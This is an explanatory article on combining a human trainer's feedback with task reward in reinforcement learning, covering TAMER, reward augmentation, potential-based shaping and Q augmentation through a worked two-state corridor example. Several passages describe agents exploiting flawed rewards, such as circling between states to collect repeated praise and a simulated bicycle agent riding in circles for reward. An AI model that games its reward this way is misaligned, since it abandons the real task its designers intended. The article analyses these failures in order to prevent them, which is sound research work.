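# Combining a human trainer's signals with the task's own reward in reinforcement learning

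## Two sources of reward and what it means to keep the task's optimum

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward normally comes from the task, such as points in a game or a penalty for every second a journey takes. An agent can also learn from a person who watches it and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing one of two keys. Many researchers have combined the two. According to *CueLearner* (2025), a paper on teaching agents with hints about how to improve an action, human input can guide learning, and access to the task's reward reduces the amount of human data the agent needs.

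If the trainer's judgement conflicts with the task's reward, the agent may settle on behaviour that the trainer approves of but that does worse at the task. The central question for any method of combining the two signals is therefore whether the best way to do the original task is still the best once the trainer's signals are included.

### Markov decision processes and Q-values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. An agent with γ close to 0 values only the immediate reward, while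 one with γ close to 1 values distant rewards almost as much as near ones (Poole and Lee, 2021, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*).

The Q-value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. Q*(s,a) is the same quantity under the best possible policy. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. The greedy policy does this with the Q-values the agent has learned so far. The task optimum is the set of policies that maximise the task reward alone, and it can contain more than one policy because actions can tie for the highest value.

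At the start the agent does not know Q* and has to estimate it from experience. In Q-learning, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′ updates its estimate as follows:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. SARSA, another common algorithm, uses the same rule but replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that it estimates values for the best policy even while the agent behaves differently, whereas SARSA is on-policy and estimates values for the policy the agent is following, including its mistakes. This difference matters once a trainer can influence the agent's choices.

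An agent that always takes the action that looks best so far may never find a better one, so it has to explore. Under an ε-greedy rule, it takes a random action with a small probability ε. Under a softmax rule, it chooses every action some of the time, and those with higher Q-values more often. The agent's behaviour policy is the one it follows while learning, including its exploration, and can differ a good deal from its greedy policy.

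### The corridor example

A corridor task with two states, A and B, is enough to compare the methods. The discount factor is 0.9. In A, the action "forward" leads to B and "stay" keeps the agent in A. In B, "finish" ends the episode with a reward of +10 and "back" leads to A. All other rewards are 0.

Because nothing follows "finish", its value is 10. Each step of delay reduces the reward's value by a tenth, so the best policy is to take the quickest route, choosing "forward" in A and then "finish" in B. The other values follow from this.

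| State | Action | Calculation | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | finish | 10 | 10 |
| A | forward | 0 + 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| B | back | 0 + 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |
| A | stay | 0 + 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |

The value of "back" is as high as 8.1, even though the action undoes the agent's progress, because Q* assumes that the agent makes the mistake once and acts perfectly afterwards. An agent that went back every time would never finish and would earn nothing. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes this property of Q-values and uses the term "action gap" for the difference in value between the best action and the second best. The gap is 1.9 in B and 0.9 in A.

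When the gap in value between two actions is small, a small error can reverse the choice between them. Bellemare and colleagues show this with their own two-state task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between eating cake and abstaining. Eating brings a reward of 1 and an even chance of landing in a bad state permanently. Abstaining is better by only a small amount ε, so an estimate that is wrong by ε can lead the greedy policy to eat every time. A mistaken trainer can have the same effect. In B, the right choice remains best as long as the trainer adds less than 1.9 to the value of "back". That figure depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward for "finish" were 100, the gap would be 19, and the same trainer would have a tenth of the influence.

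### What the two signals carry

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, use chess to contrast task reward with a trainer's signal. A chess program typically receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. This reward is sparse, because it seldom distinguishes good play from bad, and delayed, because an opening blunder and a brilliant move both earn 0 and the program learns nothing until the game ends. The reward is still "flawless by definition", because together with the transition probabilities it determines which policies are optimal, though it may not be the reward the designer meant to write down.

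Trainer signals have the opposite strengths. A person watching the agent has some idea where an action will lead, so they can convey with one key press whether it is good in the long run. The signal also arrives quickly, delayed only by the time the person takes to judge the action and press the key. But people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards, and these flaws affect their signals.

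Earlier experiments support both halves of the contrast. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a framework in which the agent learns only from trainer signals, and measured its performance by the task reward, which the agent did not receive. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, these agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while the published algorithms used for comparison cleared at most five at that point. After thousands of games, some of those algorithms cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, which the TAMER agents never approached. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain momentum, agents trained by nineteen people beat a SARSA agent tuned for performance over 20 episodes during the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it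 did.

The agent's low peak performance in Tetris is weaker evidence against the human signal than it seems, because most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, when they did not think they could improve the agent further, and the systems it was compared with used different learning algorithms. The early advantage is harder to dismiss, since four of the nineteen Mountain Car trainers had no background in computer science and did at least as well as the others.

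An agent that reacted only to actual key presses would need the trainer's attention at every step. Knox and Stone's agents instead learn a trainer model, Ĥ(s,a), which predicts the signal that the trainer would give for action a in state s. They learn it by ordinary supervised learning, with each signal as a label for the state and action that prompted it. When no signal arrives, the agent leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or left. In fast tasks, a person cannot respond to one step before the next begins, so the agent divides the credit for each signal among several recent steps, according to the probability that the trainer meant each of them. In Mountain Car, where the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was responding to an event between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. The finished model covers states on which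 the trainer never commented, and the agent can still use it after the trainer has gone. During training, though, the signals that the model has to predict may change, because Knox and Stone suspect that people raise their standards as the agent improves.

### Where the trainer's signal can enter

A typical agent uses rewards to compute values, values to derive a policy, and the policy to make each decision. Najar and Chetouani (2020) find in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, that a person's advice can enter at any of these stages.

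The simplest way to use the trainer's signals is to add them to the reward. The agent learns from R + βĤ, where the influence weight β sets how much the trainer's signals count. This approach is still in use. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained on the environment's reward alone with agents trained on that reward plus a weighted reward model learned from human feedback. It aims for a policy that better fits human preferences, so a shift away from the task's optimum may be welcome.

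The argument for adding the trainer's signal to the value function is that a trainer's approval already takes later consequences into account. A reward covers only one step, and the agent has to add later rewards to it to get the return. Knox and Stone therefore warned in 2009 that the trainer's signal is not an exact replacement for a reward function, and their TAMER agents maximise only the immediate predicted signal, Ĥ, as if γ were 0. On this reading, Ĥ resembles a Q-value, so the natural step is to add βĤ to Q.

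A designer can also leave the values alone and change the policy. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes an agent that turns the accumulated feedback into a second policy, a set of action probabilities, and multiplies these by the probabilities from its own learning. Finally, advice can affect a single decision. The agent follows a suggestion for one step and learns only from what happens next.

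The boundary between policy and decision methods is not firm. Two common methods are action biasing, in which the agent adds βĤ to Q only while choosing an action, and control sharing, in which the trainer model picks the action with some probability and the learner picks it otherwise. Najar and Chetouani class both as policy shaping because they rely on a model of the trainer, and reserve "decision biasing" for advice that the agent uses immediately. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, instead mainly separates methods that add something to the task reward from methods that leave the reward unchanged and act on another part of the learning system. His division is more useful for questions about the task optimum because the standard theorems on reward shaping apply directly only to additions to the reward.

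### Three meanings of preserving the optimum

When researchers write that a method preserves the optimum, they may be referring to the objective, the learned Q-values or the agent's behaviour. A method can preserve the optimum in one of these senses but not in another. For example, suppose the trainer in the corridor wrongly approves of going back in B, so that Ĥ(B,back) is 1 and Ĥ is 0 for every other action.

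The claim about the objective is that the combined signal has the same best policies as the task reward. As Bahrpeyma describes the problem, the agent trains on a changed task but is judged on the original one, so the question is when a solution to the changed task also solves the original. The policy invariance theorem identifies a form of added reward for which it always does. Suppose the agent learns from R + βĤ with β = 2. Going back once and then finishing is now worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1, against 10 for finishing at once, so the optimum has changed and even a perfect learner would learn the wrong thing. With β = 1, the detour is worth only 9.1 and the optimum is unchanged.

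A claim about Q-values concerns what the agent has learned after unlimited experience. Bellemare and colleagues formally define an update rule as optimality-preserving if, from any starting estimates, the highest Q-value in each state converges to the true optimal value and the Q-values of suboptimal actions end up strictly below it. The estimates for suboptimal actions can converge to the wrong values, or never converge, as long as they stay below the highest, because the greedy policy depends only on how the actions rank.

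An agent with perfect Q-values can still behave suboptimally if it does not act on them. Suppose the same trainer model, again with β = 2, affects only the choice of action, while the agent updates Q by Q-learning from the task reward and occasionally acts at random. The objective is unchanged, and the Q-values in B converge to 10 and 8.1. But when the agent chooses an action there, it compares 10 with 8.1 + 2 = 10.1 and goes back. Its behaviour policy is therefore suboptimal, even though the greedy policy for its Q-values is optimal. Knox and Stone guarded against this in 2010 by requiring the influence of Ĥ to recede with time or with repeated visits to similar states.

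Leaving the reward alone does not guarantee a correct ranking either. Q-learning finds the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If the trainer model made every decision and always chose "back" in B, the agent would never receive the +10, and estimates that started at 0 would stay at 0. An agent can also behave well while its estimates are wrong. If all Q-values start at 20 and the trainer model always chooses correctly, the agent behaves optimally from the first step, but it never tries "stay" or "back", so their values remain at 20. Without the trainer model, its greedy policy would choose wrongly in both states.

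With SARSA, the interference also changes the Q-values. If the agent always goes forward from A but the trainer model sends it back from B half the time, Q(A,forward) settles at about 7.6 instead of 9. The ranking of actions stays the same in the corridor, where "finish" is worth 10 whatever the agent does elsewhere. In a larger task the ranking might change, because the best route for an agent in full control can be a poor one for an agent that a trainer keeps pushing off course.

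How much a failure of behaviour matters depends on how long the trainer's influence lasts. In the action-choice example, the agent goes back only while β exceeds 1.9. Once β falls below that, the agent finishes, and it has nothing to relearn because its Q-values were already correct. The agent that never tried "finish", however, has to learn the task from the beginning when its trainer model stops choosing actions.

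## Adding the trainer's reward to the task's reward

Reward augmentation adds the trainer's signal to the task reward, and it works with unmodified algorithms such as Q-learning or SARSA. But a misleading signal can change which policy is optimal, as in the corridor example, and further training then brings the agent closer to the wrong policy.

The term added to the task reward can be the trainer's raw signal or a learned prediction of it, as in R + βĤ. The raw signal changes the reward only when the trainer responds, while the prediction changes it at every step, even when nobody is watching. The early systems used raw signals, and some of them had no task reward to add the signals to.

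### Systems that learned from raw signals

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met to chat. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, and it also counted playful commands such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker signals. It learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room.

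Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Most users gave too little feedback for Cobot to learn a clear preference. But the most active trainer responded 594 times and mostly rewarded "roll calls", a word game popular in LambdaMOO. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for this user with probability 0.99.

Users' feedback is the only reward that Isbell and colleagues describe for Cobot, though Knox and Stone cite it as an example of mixing human reward with ongoing reinforcement learning. Cobot had no separate task, so its success in learning preferences is no evidence that human rewards leave a task's optimum unchanged.

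The experiment revealed a difficulty with using people as a source of reward. The average reward fell over the five months, even though Cobot was learning what its main trainers wanted. Isbell and colleagues suggest that this happened because users' tastes changed as the novelty wore off and because satisfied users stopped responding. Two of the most dedicated trainers gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences. A standard learner counts silence as a reward of 0, so it rates an action lower once a user takes it for granted and stops praising it.

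Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) came closer to combining two rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. They asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. The robot used Q-learning in a world with about 10,000 states, and the trainer could use the mouse to send it a reward between −1 and +1 at any time. All but one participant succeeded.

Knox and Stone describe the kitchen agent as maximising the sum of human and environmental reward. But the only environmental reward Thomaz and colleagues mention is −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. A robot that never baked anything would do as well on that reward alone as one that baked a perfect cake. The trainers therefore supplied the goal, by picking out one of the many kinds of behaviour that tied for best.

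The clearest early example of combining the two rewards is *Dynamic Reward Shaping* (Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda, 2010), which turned a user's spoken comments to a robot into extra rewards added to the task's own. The robot learned faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning, even when some of the comments were wrong. The extra reward is meant to speed up learning, but faster learning does not show that the policy that maximizes the combined reward also maximizes the task's reward.

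### Adding a predicted signal

In their 2010 experiments on Mountain Car, Knox and Stone replaced the task reward R with R + βĤ. Ĥ, the model of the trainer's reward, came from a finished training session, so the trainer could no longer correct it. Its predictions ranged from −1 to +1, while the task gave the agent −1 for every step until it reached the goal. Learning from the combined reward outperformed learning from the task reward alone with SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that also passes each update back to earlier steps.

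Knox and Stone multiplied the weight β by 0.98 after every episode. The corridor example shows why keeping it constant is risky.

### How correct praise creates a loop

Suppose the trainer in the corridor makes no mistakes. They give +h for "forward" in A, which is the right action, and no signal for anything else. The influence weight β is 1.

Going forward and then finishing is worth h + 0.9 × 10 = h + 9. But the agent can also keep going forward and back, collecting h on every second step. Each reward is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times the one before, so the total is h + 0.81h + 0.81²h + … = h/(1 − 0.81) = h/0.19.

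| Praise h for "forward" | Value of finishing, from A | Value of circling, from A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 15.8 |

Circling becomes the better choice once h exceeds about 2.11. An agent that circles never finishes and earns nothing from the task, although the trainer has praised only the correct action. The agent receives the praise as reward every time it repeats that action, even though the trainer meant it only as feedback on a single move.

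The threshold also depends on the discount factor, γ. Circling earns the higher return when h exceeds 10(1 − γ²)/γ. With γ = 0.75, the value Thomaz and colleagues used in the kitchen, the threshold in the corridor rises to about 5.8. With γ = 0.99, it falls to 0.2. An agent that plans further ahead is easier to distract because it values later rounds of praise almost as much as the first.

In the best-known real instance, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) used SARSA(λ) to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, gaining reward while it headed towards the goal and losing none on the way back. These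 rewards came from a formula, not a person, but the flaw is the same as in the corridor, where the agent could also undo its progress without losing reward.

A penalty for undoing progress removes the loop. With h = 3, going back from B and then taking the direct route is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, compared with 10 for finishing at once. If the trainer also punishes "back" by more than 0.8, finishing at once is better again. Potential-based shaping includes such a balancing penalty in its formula for the added reward, but a trainer who gives signals freely has to provide the penalty whenever it is needed.

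### Why people's feedback invites loops

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards in the kitchen were positive. Most participants already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first suspicion, that the robot was simply earning more praise as it improved. The researchers suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot or felt bad about punishing it. Participants may also have given up on negative rewards because the robot did not visibly react to them. Several said they believed the robot would learn better from positive feedback.

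A trainer with these habits is likely to praise "forward" and give no feedback on "back", the pattern that produces the loop. Praise can cause a loop even when it carries no information. Suppose the trainer gives +c for every action. An agent in B that finishes receives 10 + c, while one that carries on forever receives c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c, so carrying on is better once c exceeds about 1.11. Adding the same amount to every action doesn't change which action is best in a single choice, but here one of the actions ends the episode, after which the agent receives no more praise.

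People also use rewards to suggest what the agent should do next. The kitchen interface let trainers attach a reward to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues argue that this makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. But the robot's algorithm credited every reward to what had just happened. In the corridor, a trainer might see the agent return to A and send a reward to encourage it to go forward. The agent would credit the reward to "back", the action it had just taken, and a reward of more than 1.9 would make going back seem better than finishing.

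In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) let people give the robot guidance about its next action. They reported significant improvements on several measures of learning in a second user study. Some of the trouble therefore came from making people use one channel for both feedback and guidance.

The kitchen results do not show that live trainers often cause endless loops. Nearly all participants taught the task successfully, the low discount factor made loops less attractive, and a person who sees an agent going in circles can stop praising it. Signals may also fade on their own, as they did for Cobot's main trainers. But a designer cannot count on them fading, because in the kitchen the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, participants said they gave more rewards once they realised their feedback was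 helping.

Replacing the raw signal with a prediction helps the agent learn more from a few signals, but it removes much of this protection. Users responded to roughly one in twenty of Cobot's actions. Suppose the corridor's trainer is more attentive and praises "forward" with +3 one time in ten. The raw signal averages 0.3 per visit, far below the threshold of 2.11, so finishing remains best. But a trainer model that ignores silence, as Knox and Stone's does, learns that "forward" earns +3 and predicts that amount every time. Because this exceeds the threshold, the agent circles instead of finishing, and it continues after the trainer has left.

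### Shrinking the influence weight

Knox and Stone's remedy was to anneal β, which gives the trainer a strong influence at the start, when the agent knows little, and gradually returns the objective to the task reward. In a finite task with γ below 1, β eventually becomes too small for the trainer's signals to make a worse action rank above a better one, so they can only break ties.

In the corridor, suppose β starts at 1 with h = 3 and is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode. After 17 episodes, the added reward for "forward" is 2.13, which still favours circling. After 18, it is 2.09, and finishing is the best policy again. If h is doubled to 6, this takes 52 episodes. The right schedule therefore depends on how large the trainer's reward is compared with the differences in value between the task's actions, which the designer usually does not know in advance.

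More seriously, β shrinks only when an episode ends. An agent that circles between A and B to collect the added reward never ends its episode, so β stays at 1 and circling remains the best policy.

A step limit solves this. With a limit of 100 steps per episode, the corridor's objective recovers after at most 1,800 steps. Exploration can also break the loop. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time has a 5% chance of choosing "finish" by accident on each visit to B, so it finishes after about 20 visits on average. Escaping by chance is harder in larger tasks. If it took five particular random actions in a row, each with a 5% chance, the agent would succeed about once in three million attempts.

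Knox and Stone note that some policies in Mountain Car never reach the goal. They raise this because it violates an assumption of the policy invariance theorem, but it also matters for annealing. Every step in the task has a reward of −1, and Ĥ is never above 1. While β is below 1, each step's net reward is therefore negative, and the agent cannot build up a positive total by driving around forever. With β = 10, a step with Ĥ = 1 would have a net reward of 9, so the agent could build up a positive total without reaching the goal.

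The designer can also shrink β at regular intervals. Multiplying it by 0.98 every 100 steps would restore the corridor's objective after 1,800 steps, even if the agent never finished an episode. But β may be close to 0 by the time the agent reaches a part of the task where the trainer's judgement would have helped. The other option Knox and Stone allow is to reduce the trainer's influence as the agent revisits similar states. The trainer then keeps their influence in unfamiliar states, but in a large task the designer has to decide which states count as similar.

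### What the Q-values retain

After the objective is restored, the agent at first keeps its old behaviour, because its Q-values still include the earlier rewards. For example, an agent that has fully learned the corridor with h = 3 and β = 1 values "forward" in A at 15.8, "back" in B at 14.2 and "finish" at 10. If the designer now sets β to 0, finishing is the best policy, but the agent still goes back because its value for "back" is higher.

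The error takes time to disappear because the inflated value of "back" depends on the inflated value of "forward", which depends on the value of "back". If the agent updated all its Q-values once per round with a learning rate of 0.1, "back" would take 41 rounds to fall below 10. Gradual annealing spreads the correction out but does not avoid the delay. If an agent has already learned to circle, its greedy policy therefore needs at least the 18 episodes calculated above to recover.

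The agent corrects the effects of excessive praise through ordinary experience, because it keeps choosing the overvalued action, receives less than it expected and lowers its estimate. The effects of excessive punishment can last much longer. Suppose a trainer punishes "finish" by 12, so that its value falls to −2, while circling without praise is worth 0. After the punishment stops, the agent still avoids "finish" and receives no new evidence about it, so the estimate stays at −2 until exploration makes the agent try the action again.

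## Shaping rewards that provably leave the best policy unchanged

In the corridor, praise for "forward" created a loop because the agent could collect it repeatedly and never had to give it back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards that cannot have this effect. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives an extra reward of

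F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's own discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. The policy invariance theorem states that the best policies for R + F are exactly the best policies for R, whatever potentials the designer chooses, subject to a condition on how episodes end.

### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

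[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. In a task that goes on forever, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The other term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

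The cancellation happens on every path, so it also holds on average when actions have random outcomes. Shaping therefore changes the optimal value of every action in a state by the same amount, from Q*(s,a) to Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Klassen (2016) points out in slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the values of any other policy shift by this amount too. A policy that is nearly optimal for the combined reward is therefore nearly optimal for the task.

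In the corridor, let Φ(B) be 3 and let Φ be 0 in A and at the end of the episode.

| State | Action | Task reward | Extra reward F | Q* for the combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forward | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 9 |
| A | stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| B | finish | 10 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 7 |
| B | back | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5.1 |

An agent that goes from A to B and back earns 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0, however often it repeats the loop. Going forward and finishing earns 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, as before. In B, the values of both actions have dropped by 3, so the gap between them is still 1.9.

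### The end of an episode

When an episode ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in the shaped return. The agent's actions determine where the episode ends, so a nonzero potential at the final state can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent gets 1,000γ for choosing the first ending and 100 + 10γ for choosing the second, so it prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1.

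Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Leaving out the extra reward on the last step, which Grześ had suggested earlier, is not enough because the potential of the state before that step stays in the sum.

This condition explains why constant praise was harmful in the corridor. A trainer who gives +c for every action is giving potential-based rewards, with a potential of −10c in A, in B and at the end of the episode, since 0.9 × (−10c) + 10c = c. If the potential at the end were zero, the agent would receive 10c for finishing instead of c, which would exactly offset the praise it loses by ending the episode.

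Episodes can also end at a step limit. Suppose the designer stops each episode in the corridor after three steps and sets Φ(B) to 20. An agent that goes forward, back and forward again is in B when the episode ends and gets 0.9³ × 20 = 14.6, while the direct route still gives 9. If the designer sets B's potential to zero for that last step, the back-and-forth route gives nothing. B can keep its usual potential at all other steps.

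### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in at least one task, though not necessarily in every task. Praise of 1 for "forward", with no signal for anything else, is not potential-based because it has no matching penalty for going back. Finishing is still the best policy here, since circling is better only when the praise exceeds 2.11. If "finish" were worth 1 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.21, and the same praise would make circling the best policy.

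According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". For any added reward without the potential-based form, a task can be constructed in which it makes the learned policy worse. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) says the potential-based form is needed when nothing is known about the task's dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state.

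A designer who knows the task has more freedom in changing the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies every reward change that preserves the best policies of a given task. This freedom has limited practical use here, because someone who knew the dynamics and the reward completely could often compute the best policy without a trainer.

### Trainers judge actions, but potentials rate states

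The theorem allows any potentials, but good ones are close to the best return the agent can achieve from each state. In the corridor, these returns are 9 for A and 10 for B. A designer can often estimate them. Klassen describes a grid world in which a move succeeds 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps the agent still needs.

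A trainer's signals do not provide such a rating, because Ĥ has a value for every action in a state, while Φ has one value for the whole state. With state potentials, the designer can favour an action only through the state it leads to. If a robot can reach the same spot in a single action by either an efficient route or a wasteful one, both routes earn the same extra reward, so that reward cannot reflect the trainer's disapproval of the wasteful route.

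In 2010, Knox and Stone tried to get around this by giving each state the potential of its most approved action, Φ(s) = max Ĥ(s,a), with the maximum over actions a. As they noted, this uses the information in Ĥ about states but not about actions. All the information about actions can be lost. Suppose a perfect trainer model for the corridor predicts +1 for "forward" and "finish" and −1 for "stay" and "back". The maximum is +1 in both states, so A and B have the same potential. The agent receives −0.1 for "forward", "stay" and "back" alike, and −1 for "finish". It cannot learn from these rewards which action the trainer preferred.

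If the trainer mistakenly approves only of going back from B, then B has a positive potential and A has none. The agent therefore earns a bonus for entering B, even though the trainer was praising it for leaving.

Knox and Stone's formula also omits γ, so the extra reward is a constant times the difference between two potentials. The terms then cancel exactly only if γ is 1. With γ at 0.9 and Φ(B) at 3, each circle in the corridor adds a reward of 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 instead of 0. This is too little to make circling the better choice, which would take a Φ(B) above about 21, but the theorem no longer rules out such a change in the best policy. Knox and Stone did not include this method among the four they used in their later experiments.

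### Potentials that depend on the action

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. Φ(s,a) can then represent the kind of judgement a trainer gives. They proposed two ways of turning this potential into a reward.

In look-ahead advice, an agent that takes action a in state s, and will take a′ in the next state s′, receives

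F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

Here a′ is the next action that the agent's update rule uses. The terms in the sum cancel as before, leaving −Φ(s,a), which now differs between actions. The agent learns Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,a), so it has to add Φ(s,a) back whenever it compares actions.

Suppose the trainer approves of "forward" in A, and the designer sets Φ(A,forward) to 3 and all other potentials to 0. Shaping then subtracts 3 from the agent's reward for going forward. The learned value of "forward" is 9 − 3 = 6, while that of "stay" is still 8.1, so an agent that compared these values would stay. Once the agent adds the potentials back, it compares 9 with 8.1 and goes forward.

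Harutyunyan and colleagues point out this reversal. If an expert gives a potential of 1 to a favoured action and 0 to everything else, the agent is punished with −1 for taking the favoured action. Adding the potential back repairs the final ranking and also makes the agent follow the advice from the start, because it compares 3 with 0 when all learned values are 0.

Look-back advice uses the previous state and action, written here as s₋ and a₋:

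F = Φ(s,a) − Φ(s₋,a₋)/γ

The agent receives the full credit for an action immediately, then loses that credit divided by the discount factor on the next step, whatever it does then. With Φ(A,forward) at 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, it gets 3 for going forward and loses 3.33 on its next action. The discounted total for a circle is 3 − 0.9 × 3.33 = 0. In B, "finish" and "back" have the same deduction, so the agent can compare their Q-values directly, without adding anything back.

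Look-back advice has the drawback that the reward depends on the previous step, which the state does not record. Standard convergence results assume no such dependence, and according to Harutyunyan and colleagues, Wiewiora and colleagues worked out the theory only for look-ahead advice. Look-back advice also needs care when episodes end. If the trainer approved of "finish", the episode would end before the bonus was cancelled, so the designer would have to cancel it on the same step.

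### Q augmentation is look-ahead advice

In Q augmentation, the agent replaces Q with Q + βĤ, both when it chooses actions and when it computes updates. The designer doesn't change the reward, but Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, observed that the method is equivalent to look-ahead advice, a form of shaping, with the trainer model as the potential.

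An ordinary update moves Q(s,a) by the learning rate α times the error r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a). With Q + βĤ in place of Q, the error becomes

r + γ[Q(s′,a′) + βĤ(s′,a′)] − [Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a)]

The same terms in a different order are

r + [γβĤ(s′,a′) − βĤ(s,a)] + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The expression in square brackets is the look-ahead reward for Φ = βĤ. The agent also adds the potential back by choosing actions according to Q + βĤ. Knox and Stone state the equivalence for tasks with finitely many states and actions, and for agents whose choices depend only on the differences between action values, as under ε-greedy and softmax rules.

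Suppose the agent keeps its values in a table, and let P(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a). As long as βĤ does not change, each update moves P by exactly as much as it moves Q, and the error above is r + γP(s′,a′) − P(s,a). P therefore follows the ordinary update rule with the task reward alone. The trainer affects only P's initial value, which is βĤ if Q begins at 0.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, had already proved the corresponding result for state potentials. An agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. Wiewiora advised setting the starting Q-values instead of using shaping rewards in tasks with a manageable number of states.

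Q-learning finds the right values from any initial values, provided the agent keeps trying every action and reduces its learning rate suitably. A wrong trainer model therefore cannot change what the agent eventually learns. Suppose the trainer approves of going back from B, with βĤ(B,back) = 5.

| Action in B | βĤ | Sum at the start | Q after learning | Sum after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finish | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
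| back | 5 | 5 | 3.1 | 8.1 |

Q(B,back) settles at 3.1, which is 5 below its true value. Adding the trainer's 5 brings the sum back up to 8.1, so "finish" still has the higher total. The same 5 would keep the agent going back if the designer added it to the reward or used it only in choosing actions. Q augmentation avoids this because the agent also includes the 5 in its updates and so learns to correct for it.

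### Why β should stay fixed

In their 2012 experiments, Knox and Stone annealed β for every method except Q augmentation. After learning, Q contains a correction for one particular value of βĤ, so the correction no longer fits if the designer changes β.

The damage can be worst when the trainer was right. Suppose βĤ(B,finish) is 5 and all other predictions are 0. After learning, Q(B,finish) is 5 and Q(B,back) is 8.1. With the trainer's 5 added, "finish" has a value of 10, so the agent finishes. If the designer now sets β to 0, that value drops to 5 and the agent goes back. At a learning rate of 0.1, it would go back about 50 times before the value of "back" fell below 5, unless exploration made it try "finish" sooner.

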